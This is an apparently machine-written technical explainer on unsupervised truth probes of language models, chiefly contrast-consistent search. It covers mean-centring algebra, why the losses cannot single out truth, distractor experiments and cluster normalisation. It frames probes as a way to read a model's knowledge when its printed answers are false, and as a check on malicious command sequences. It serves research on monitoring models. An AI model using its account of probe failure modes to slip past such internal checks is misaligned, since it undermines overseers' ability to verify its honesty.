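# Separating truth from answer-format artifacts in contrast-pair probes of language models

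## Contrast pairs, truth probes and yes-saying

A contrast-pair probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether a text is true. A researcher answers a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with "Yes" and once with "No", then runs the model on both texts. The texts differ only in the answer, so one is true and the other is false. Over many such contrast pairs, any regular difference in the model's internal state between the true texts and the false ones should stand out.

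The two texts in a pair also differ in their answer words, "Yes" and "No", and in whether they affirm or deny what the question asks about. For "Are cats mammals?", "Yes" is probably also the answer the model itself would give, since most writing about cats treats them as mammals. A probe fitted to this one pair could be tracking any of these differences. Adding "Are cats reptiles?" helps a little, because the true text then ends in "No" and a probe that had only learned to recognise "Yes" would get it wrong. But it doesn't separate truth from the model's own preferred answer, which is probably still the true one.

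Researchers probe a model's internal state because it can carry the correct answer even when the model's output is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons to expect this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Training on human text can lead a model to repeat human mistakes, and training on human ratings can reward errors that the raters miss. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits a probe to contrast pairs without labels showing which half of each pair is true. Later work builds on CCS, including *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true. That interpretation holds only if the probe has picked up truth and not some other feature of the pairs.

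### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Like most researchers in this area, they used the activation at the final token. Each activation can depend only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the final activation can reflect the whole text.

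A linear probe turns one activation into one score. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation, θ is the list of weights and b is the constant. Since θ has as many entries as x, it defines a direction in activation space. If true texts lie towards one end of that direction and false texts towards the other, it is a truth direction, at least for those texts. Fitting a probe adjusts θ and b without changing the model, so the probe provides a second readout, separate from the model's printed answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares the two readouts on a single run of a model and reports that models can encode which of two events causes the other while their Yes/No answers fail to express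 it.

Accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) both measure how well a probe does. Accuracy is the share of texts or questions it classifies correctly, usually with 0.5 as the dividing line. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true text scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true text scores higher in three of the four possible true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC doesn't depend on the dividing line. A probe that gives every true text 0.9 and every false text 0.8 has an AUROC of 1, but it classifies every text as true, so its accuracy on a balanced set is only 50%.

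AUROC values below 0.5 are also informative. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns any AUROC into one minus itself, with ties counted as half. A value near 0 therefore means an almost perfect ranking in reverse. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain statements and had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. The pattern fits a direction that tracks the truth of the base proposition, which is the claim without the "not", rather than the truth of the whole sentence.

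### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS first turns each question q into a pair of texts, x⁺ with one answer and x⁻ with the other. The answers need not be "Yes" and "No", but exactly one of them must be right. Burns and colleagues used "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, "choice 1" and "choice 2" for other tasks, and complete sentences for one dataset.

The next step is mean-centring. The most conspicuous difference between the activations of x⁺ and x⁻ is that one follows "Yes" and the other "No", and a naive classifier would latch on to it. CCS therefore computes the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. A toy case with a single number per text shows the idea. Say that "Yes" contributes +5 and "No" −5, and that a true text gets +1 and a false one −1:

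| Text | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | 6 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | −6 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes (false) | 4 | −1 |
| Are cats reptiles? No (true) | −4 | 1 |

Centring changes the number from one that mostly separates "Yes" from "No" to one that separates true from false. The toy case favours the method because the effects of the answer word and the truth simply add up, and "Yes" is the correct answer to half the questions. Centring removes only the average effect of the answer word. Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in all their datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an imbalance can stop the method from working.

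Now comes the fitting, and since there are no labels, something else has to stand in for them. Burns and colleagues used the logic of negation. If p(x⁺) is the probability that "Yes" is true and p(x⁻) the probability that "No" is true, the two should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from that:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to every text, which would be useless. So there is a second term, the confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two outputs is close to 0:

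L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

CCS adds the two terms, averages the sum over all pairs, and adjusts θ and b to minimize the result. To answer a question, it computes the averaged prediction ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] and answers "Yes" if this exceeds 0.5.

Take the pair about cats and mammals, and suppose five different probes give it the following outputs.

| p("… Yes") | p("… No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
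|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The first probe behaves as intended. The second and third favor neither answer, so the confidence loss penalizes them. The fourth classifies both answers as true, which is incoherent and gives it a high loss, but its averaged prediction is still on the correct side of 0.5. The fifth wrongly treats "No" as the true answer, yet has the lowest loss in the table.

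Part of that comes only from how the formula is written. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They replaced it with a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With that repair, the first and fifth probes both have a loss of 0.02. No repair of this kind can do better than a tie. Negation works the same way for falsehood as for truth, so a probe that gets every label wrong is exactly as consistent as one that gets every label right, and the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true".

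Someone still has to fix the sign by deciding which group contains the true statements. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored each set of predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also described how the sign could in principle be fixed without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that the joined statement falls into is therefore the false one. This assumes that the model handles "and" correctly.

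Choosing the better sign also raises the chance baseline, because a probe with 30% accuracy becomes one with 70% and none can score below 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured probes with random, untrained weights under this rule and found an average accuracy of about 75% on some easy datasets. CCS did better, but its accuracy there should be compared with 75%, not 50%. In a reply to the post, one of the CCS researchers objected to calling the gap modest, since going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. Both the higher baseline and this objection seem fair. Roger also found that on new questions the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe gets by giving 0.4 to every text (third row of the table). The probe often called both halves of a pair true, or both false, but averaging still gave the right answer, much as in the fourth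 row. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the outputs obey the laws of probability that motivated the method.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models that are now several generations old, and on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, textual inference, story endings, everyday reasoning and yes/no questions. They drew up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, used 60% for fitting and the rest for testing, and phrased every task in about nine templates (the fixed wording around the question). They compared CCS with the model's own answers, which they called zero-shot because the model saw no worked examples. Because models often favour one answer word, Burns and colleagues also calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until each word was chosen half the time. As an upper bound, they used a logistic regression probe fitted with the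 correct labels.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes the sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from sampling questions at no more than 0.8 percentage points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the four-point advantage of CCS. But T5 alone accounts for well over half of that advantage, and without T5 the average gain falls to just under two points. CCS also varied less across templates, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for the calibrated answers. It scored 12.5 points below the labelled probe, which shows how much linearly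 readable information it left unused.

The result that attracted the most attention came from a test with a misleading prefix. The researchers began each prompt with a handful of questions and absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. If the model imitated the prefix, its answers should get worse while its internal information stayed intact. The results for UnifiedQA matched this prediction. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

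This evidence is weaker than it looks. The prefix hardly affected most of the other models. A prefix filled with correct answers gave similar results, so, as the researchers acknowledged, the drop may come from the unusual text and have little to do with imitating falsehood. The results also depended on where the researchers read the activations. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder, but on the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. Close to the output, the probe seems to have tracked what the model was going to answer.

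Two further experiments help show whether CCS only detects the answer word. In the first, the researchers fitted CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others, where the answer words could be entirely different. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as answer words, averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. A probe that only detected the word "positive" could not have done that. In the second, they moved the answer word from the end of the prompt to the middle but still read the last token. CCS then reached 93.7% on Amazon reviews with a version of DeBERTa whose own outputs gave 71.6%. These results count against the idea that CCS only detects the answer word, but they don't rule out a feature that all these tasks share, such as how well an answer fits the text around it.

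Later results are less uniform. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b with nine datasets and 30 random starting points for each. Reading the answer token, they got 100% accuracy on simple comparisons, 99% on statements about cities and 87% on film reviews, but 59% and 54% on two reasoning datasets, close to guessing. On some of the datasets in between, accuracy depended heavily on the starting point.

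### What the losses leave open

Farquhar and colleagues disproved the argument for CCS, that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation, by showing that a probe can reach zero loss, as the loss is written, by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero, and the averaged prediction is 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. The proof shows only that such probes exist in theory. A linear probe may be unable to express a given one, and training may never arrive at it. Still, a low loss is not evidence that the probe has found truth in particular.

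When CCS works, it seems to depend more on its confidence loss than on its consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem removed one loss at a time on five datasets where CCS had done well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but dropped to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. They attributed this to the confidence loss pulling the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. In well-made contrast pairs, the largest remaining variation is often the difference between true and false, so the probe finds it. There was already a hint of this in the 2022 results, where taking the direction of greatest variation among the differences between paired activations gave 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS.

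The probe depends mostly on the pairs, so a flaw in the pairs becomes a flaw in the probe. For example, CCS did little better than chance on COPA, a dataset that asks for the more likely cause or effect of an everyday event. Schouten and Bloem found that the direction with the strongest contrast separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as gracious guests from hungry guests. The two options in a COPA question often differ in mood as well as in correctness, and in this model mood was the stronger signal. The second-strongest direction predicted the correct option with 70% accuracy.

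### Agreement without content

Questionnaire designers had a similar problem with human respondents. Some people tend to agree with an item whatever it states, which psychologists call acquiescence or yes-saying. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, on a questionnaire for Brazilian school students, describes young people who favour the 4 and 5 on a five-point scale regardless of what the item is about. On a ten-item test of authoritarian attitudes where agreement always counts as authoritarian, someone who marked 5 throughout would get the maximum of 50 points and look like an extreme authoritarian, although the answers contain no information about that person's politics. Designers balance their scales for this reason. If five of the items were worded the other way and scored in reverse, the same answers would total 30, the midpoint. A similar problem may have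 affected the F scale, a well-known mid-twentieth-century measure of authoritarianism. It correlated with ethnocentrism, rigidity and suggestibility, among other traits, but *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a 1956 report from the Educational Testing Service, warned that agreement with the way the items were worded might explain those correlations better than their content did.

In a contrast pair, "Yes" expresses agreement. If "Yes" is the correct answer to 90 of 100 questions, a direction that separates "Yes" from "No" will score 90%, even if it carries no information about the subject of the questions. Mean-centring prevents this, but the probe could still track the sentiment of an answer or the answer the model is about to produce. A good score on the data used for fitting doesn't show whether the probe has found truth or one of these other features.

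Researchers now use truth directions as measuring instruments, so it matters more whether a direction tracks truth or something else. *Social Priors* (2026) fits one on the model Qwen3-32B, freezes it, and applies it to finetuned copies of the model to see which of four described worlds they treat as real. Its direction has an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and again among negated ones, so the reversal that Poulis and colleagues saw in early layers does not affect it. This rules out one rival explanation, but only for bare statements in one model. The scores of a probe built from questions and answers could also reflect the answer word, the template, the answer the model is about to give, or the plausibility of the text. Before calling a direction a truth direction, a researcher must show that none of these would have produced the same scores.

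## What centring removes from a contrast pair, and what it leaves

Mean-centring is meant to remove the effect of the answer word, leaving truth as the main difference between the two halves of a pair. Simple algebra shows when this works and which other features remain alongside truth.

### The parts of an activation

Code every two-valued feature as +1 or −1. Let s be the answer word, +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". Let c be the right answer to the question, +1 if it is yes and −1 if it is no. Let d be any other two-valued feature of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. A text is true when its answer word matches the right answer, so its truth is the product cs. The activation is then a sum of contributions:

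x = m + s·a + c·b + cs·g + d·e + ds·h

The vectors m, a, b, g, e and h have the same dimension as the activation. The vector m is common to all texts, a is the contribution of the answer word, and b is the contribution of the right answer, regardless of which answer word follows the question. The truth direction is g. The feature d contributes e to both halves of a pair. It also contributes h through its interaction with the answer word. In the animal example, ds is +1 for an animal question answered "Yes" and for a question without animals answered "No", and −1 for the other two combinations. A complete expansion would also contain the products cd and cds, and cds matters later.

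Suppose that yes and no are right equally often and that d is balanced too. Over all the "Yes" texts, the terms with c and d average to zero, so the "Yes" average is m + a. The "No" average is m − a. Subtracting each average from its own texts leaves

x̃ = c·b + cs·g + d·e + ds·h

and the difference between the two halves of a pair is

x̃⁺ − x̃⁻ = 2(c·g + d·h).

Centring removes the effect of the answer word, as intended. The vectors b and e drop out of the difference because both halves contain them. This leaves a truth term and a distractor term, each a feature of the question multiplied by a fixed vector. Without labels, we can't tell from the equation that g is the one that stands for truth.

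The lengths of the two vectors then decide which of them a method finds. Let g have length 1 and h length 2, at right angles to each other. The four kinds of question give these differences:

| Right answer | Mentions an animal | Difference along g | Difference along h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +2 | +4 |
| Yes | No | +2 | −4 |
| No | Yes | −2 | +4 |
| No | No | −2 | −4 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If all four kinds are equally common, the variance is 4 along g and 16 along h, so PCA picks h. Splitting the questions by the sign of that component sorts them perfectly by whether they mention an animal, but gets the right answer only half the time. If the lengths of g and h were swapped, the same procedure would get every answer right.

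CCS has the same weakness. Along both g and h, the two halves of a pair get opposite scores, so the probe's two outputs add up to 1 and the consistency loss is zero. The confidence loss is lower along the longer vector, because weights of a given size turn it into outputs closer to 0 and 1.

### Two theorems about the losses

Farquhar and colleagues proved the same point in two theorems, without assuming anything about vectors. The first theorem underlies the animal probe in the previous section, which outputs (1 + ds)/2 in the notation used here. Replacing d with c gives the probe that CCS is meant to find, and the loss is the same.

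One could object that real probes never reach zero loss, and that truth might still do better than its rivals among the imperfect ones. The second theorem deals with this. Take any probe, however good or bad, and any way of sorting the questions into yes and no. There is another probe with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions in that way. (The theorem uses the symmetric version of the confidence loss.)

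For each question, the proof keeps the old probe's outputs if they already give the desired answer and otherwise replaces each output with one minus itself. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is the square of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1, and the replacement only reverses the sign of that sum, so the loss stays at 0.01. The confidence loss depends on the smallest of the two outputs and their complements, which is still 0.1 because the replacement swaps each output with its complement. But the averaged prediction goes from 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer flips from "Yes" to "No". There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the old probe can be changed to give any of them without changing the loss.

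A linear probe can track ds only if the model's activations contain a usable h, so whether the probe picks up distractors instead of truth depends on the model and the text.

### Random words, opinions and templates

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by inserting distractors into the text. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions), all of which are now old. On each model they ran CCS, PCA on the differences between the halves of each pair, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. They also trained a logistic regression on labels to serve as a ceiling, and repeated every method with 50 random seeds.

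In the first experiment, the texts were film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to both halves of a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both halves of the rest. With the ordinary prompt, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. With the extra word, their accuracy fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated banana from shed instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. But on DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, the right choice was the strongest component and the random word was the second. PCA and k-means still found the right choice, while CCS found one or the other, depending on the seed. The two datasets look like the two cases of the algebra, h longer than g and g longer than h.

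Real prompts don't end with "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distractor, the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduced her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. The effect was clear after one statement of her view in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only after about five in the instruction-tuned model.

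The probes may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged, they may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's opinion. If d is her opinion, then ds is +1 exactly when the two words match. Both explanations describe this term, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The difference matters little to someone building a probe, since neither Alice's belief nor the word match is the truth about the review.

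The third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. Worked examples in the prompt showed her naming the topic of a text correctly unless it was a company, in which case she gave the wrong answer. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on these texts while still doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers. If d is +1 for other topics and −1 for companies, these CCS probes followed the term cds, which is truth with its sign reversed for companies. The effect was less robust than the others. T5-FLAN-XXL scored highly on both kinds of topic, and the effect did not appear in a later replication, described below.

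The last experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with three templates and no added distractor. The default template asked whether a given answer was true or false. The second first told the model to interpret the question literally and not fall for myths. The third presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default template and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The other models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues argued that such instructions should make no difference to a probe that detects knowledge. That seems too strong, because an instruction to read questions literally can change how the model interprets them, and the TruthfulQA labels assume the literal reading. But the result does show that a researcher who tries several templates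 and keeps the most accurate one is using the labels.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also describe a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped to show CCS tracking the beliefs of people with that stance, as they expected it would, but got inconsistent, inaccurate probes. They were still more than 95% confident that CCS itself was very unlikely to directly help with implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

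Newer evidence shows that distractors can occur naturally in a dataset. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on political claims from a fact-checking website. Each claim had a label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, all the methods that worked without labels for the task, except ensembles of PCA probes, produced answers closer to the political labels. They also planted distractors in solutions to school mathematics problems. A note that a character agreed with the solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5, and a change of tense by less than 2. We would expect this ordering if the damage depends on how strongly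 the model represents the distractor. Methods that read the model's own answers also failed on the political claims, so centring can't fully explain the failures.

### Why a random word survives centring

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues that the banana result seemed impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives both halves the same output, which should produce the worst possible consistency loss. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the post, answered the objection.

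Shah's answer was that the probe detects the exclusive or (XOR) of the random word and the answer word, not the random word alone. This XOR is true when exactly one of "the text ends in Banana" and "the answer is the negative one" holds. In the coding used above, an XOR is a product of two features, up to sign, so the probe follows ds·h and gives the two halves opposite outputs. The result detects "Banana" only after CCS averages them into one prediction per question.

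Marks then asked why centring doesn't remove the interaction ds·h, since it is meant to remove the answer word. Centring removes s·a, the part that is the same for all "Yes" texts. The interaction has a plus sign for half of the "Yes" texts and a minus sign for the other half, so its average is zero and centring leaves it in place. Shah added that more normalisation of the same kind would not help, because the intended signal is also an interaction. For film reviews, truth is the product of the review's sentiment and the answer word, so a procedure that removed every interaction with the answer word would also remove truth.

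This explanation requires models to represent such products along directions of their own, and Marks found that very hard to believe. His reason was that it would ruin ordinary probes. Take two features u and v, and suppose the activation contains u·q + uv·r, with q and r at right angles. Fit a labelled probe for u on texts where v is always −1. The part that varies with u there is u(q − r), so the probe points along q − r. Now apply it to texts where v is +1. The score is

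u(q + r)·(q − r) = u(|q|² − |r|²).

If q and r are equally long, the score is zero for every text, so the probe is useless. Real probes often work on new kinds of text, so Marks concluded that such interactions couldn't be common. Shah replied that q is normally longer than r, so the score keeps the right sign. But if centring has removed q, as it does for the answer word, the score becomes −u|r|², so he predicted that the probe would reverse every answer, giving an accuracy of about 0%.

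Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute Shah's explanation and ended up agreeing with it. He put "Alice:" in front of half of a set of statements, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and its negation, and "Bob:" in front of the other half. He then read Llama-2-13B's activations at the final full stop and fitted labelled linear probes for each feature and for the XORs of features. A probe could read the XOR of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for that combination. After he centred the negated and affirmative statements separately, no probe could read "not", but probes could still read its XORs with "Alice" and with truth, as Shah's explanation requires.

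Not all of this accuracy is evidence of a separate direction. A linear probe can always compute the OR of the two separate features ("Alice" or "not"), which agrees with the XOR in three of the four combinations, so chance is effectively 75%. As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameters. Probes could still detect the words, but their accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%. This suggests that the accuracy above 75% comes from something the model learned, not just from having thousands of dimensions.

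Other attempts in the comments on that post were less successful. One commenter tried the XOR of "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model and reached at most 75% accuracy, compared with more than 90% for each feature alone. Another used the very small Pythia-70m and beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. Marks's sample was small, with 1,500 statements in each of the two datasets and activations of 5,120 numbers. Splitting it into fitting and test data produced some accuracies far below chance in the shuffled model. He repeated the test with 10,000 texts, partly to check this.

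So these interactions exist in at least some models, though not necessarily for every pair of features. They also tend to be weak. In Marks's data, "not" appeared on the first principal component and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. This weakness may explain why ordinary probes generalise as well as they do. It gives less protection to probes trained on centred contrast pairs, because centring removes the strong main effect of the answer word, and the probe may then pick up any of the word's remaining interactions, including truth.

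### How much the pairs contribute

If the loss doesn't single out truth, CCS's accuracy must largely come from something else, which Scott Emmons suggested was the pairs themselves. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he argued that PCA on the differences between the two halves of each pair had nearly matched CCS in the original experiments, even though PCA doesn't use a consistency loss or probabilities.

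The two methods resemble each other more than their descriptions suggest. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" half and the "No" half along some direction. After centring, both average zero, and the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E stands for the average over pairs. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use this formula to connect the two methods. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which is what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the variance when the two halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which is what the consistency loss rewards. By looking for the largest variance, PCA pursues both goals at once.

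Farquhar and colleagues found supporting evidence on their own models. CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. On Chinchilla, k-means did about as well as CCS and varied much less across random seeds.

There is an exception. Schouten and Bloem read Llama-2-7b both at the answer word and at the full stop after it. At the answer word, PCA did nearly as well as CCS on most datasets. At the full stop, it collapsed on three of the nine:

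| Dataset | CCS, median (%) | Largest component (%) | Best of the next four components (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

The information was there, but on a smaller component. Schouten and Bloem think PCA probably chose a direction with high overall variance. Such a direction can make E(X²) and E(Y²) large even when the two halves don't lie on opposite sides, which CCS would penalise. So Emmons's point holds when the probe reads the answer word, where the contrast is strongest. When the probe reads later in the text, checking that the halves are opposites still seems worthwhile. In either case, looking only at the largest component risks missing the information, and inspecting the next few takes almost no extra work.

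### Unequal numbers of yes and no

So far yes and no have been right equally often. If they are not, centring removes part of the truth signal. Write c̄ for the average of c, which is 0.8 when yes is right for 90% of the questions. The average "Yes" text now contains c̄·g and the average "No" text −c̄·g, because most "Yes" texts are true and most "No" texts are false. Centring subtracts these along with the answer word, and the truth part of the difference shrinks from 2c·g to

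2(c − c̄)·g.

Its variance falls from 4|g|² to 4(1 − c̄²)|g|². At 90/10, the fraction left is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

| Split between yes and no | Truth variance left after centring |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100% |
| 80/20 | 64% |
| 90/10 | 36% |
| 99/1 | 4% |
| 100/0 | 0% |

The distractor keeps its full variance as long as d is balanced and unrelated to c. If the distractor is 0.8 times as long as g, it has 64% of the variance that truth has on balanced questions. PCA therefore picks out truth when the questions are balanced and the distractor when they are split 90/10.

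Centring also leaves the questions with unequal margins. With a 90/10 split between yes and no answers, c − c̄ is +0.2 for a question whose right answer is yes and −1.8 for one whose right answer is no. Without noise, both values still have the correct sign. With noise, many of the yes questions, which make up 90% of the data, end up on the wrong side of zero.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tested the effect by leaving out some of the yes or no questions from two of the original datasets. Accuracy and AUROC fell considerably from a 20/80 split onwards on IMDb film reviews, and from 10/90 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Centring shifts every difference along g by the same amount, which doesn't change how the questions rank, so the fall in AUROC suggests that the fitting probably found a worse direction. Moving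 the dividing line between "Yes" and "No" won't repair that.

Researchers who have labels or write the questions themselves can remedy this by using equal numbers of questions whose answers are yes and no. But CCS was meant to work without labels. The need for them matters most in the uses that make unsupervised probes attractive, such as checking whether each of thousands of proposed plans would be catastrophic, when the answer is almost always no.

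One result doesn't fit the algebra. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions among their mathematics problems from 0% to 100%. When all the solutions used for fitting were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as predicted. When all were incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set. Centring should have removed truth entirely in both cases, because c is constant in each. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. The model may not treat c as two-valued. If it represents some wrong solutions as much more wrong than others, but all correct solutions as alike, the truth signal would still vary among the wrong ones. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

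Their other test, which was closer to a practical use, was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the fitting data. At 99% and 100%, none of the methods that used this data without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The best alternative was a probe trained only on labelled, easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

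### Centring within clusters

If centring fails because a distractor has a plus sign in some pairs and a minus sign in others, one could sort the pairs by the distractor and centre each group separately. Laurito and colleagues turned this idea into cluster normalisation, a four-step method that needs neither labels nor a list of distractors.

1. For each pair, average the activations of the two halves.
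2. Group the pairs by these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, centre the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, and scale each to unit variance.
4. Fit CCS or PCA on the result.

The average of a pair is m + c·b + d·e. The answer word, truth and the interaction ds cancel because each has opposite signs in the two halves. If d·e is the most prominent remaining term, the clusters will group questions by d. Inside a cluster where every question has d = +1, the interaction is s·h, which is the same for all "Yes" texts, so centring removes it along with the effect of the answer word. Truth survives if "yes" and "no" are equally common as correct answers within the cluster.

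Laurito and colleagues repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, mainly on Mistral-7B. They compared ordinary centring over the whole dataset with centring within clusters. In both cases they centred the test data the ordinary way, because a new text might not belong to any of the clusters.

| Experiment and method | Ordinary centring | Within clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
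| Random words, PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion, PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Default template, CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Default template, PCA | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The gain on random words is large for both methods, and Laurito and colleagues saw a similar improvement across five other models. With Alice's opinion, CCS gained a lot and PCA almost nothing. On Mistral-7B, her opinion had reduced most CCS probes to chance accuracy, but only a few had tracked the opinion itself. The researchers tried the unstated-opinion experiment on three models and could not reproduce the earlier result, because accuracy was high with either kind of centring. The distractor effects in the 2023 experiments were real, but their size varies a good deal between models.

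Clustering did not change the results in the template experiment, because all the questions in one run share the same template and so can't be separated by it. The table shows the default template on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes many common misconceptions. With the professor's instructions, CCS scored 0.76 and PCA 0.79, again with either kind of centring.

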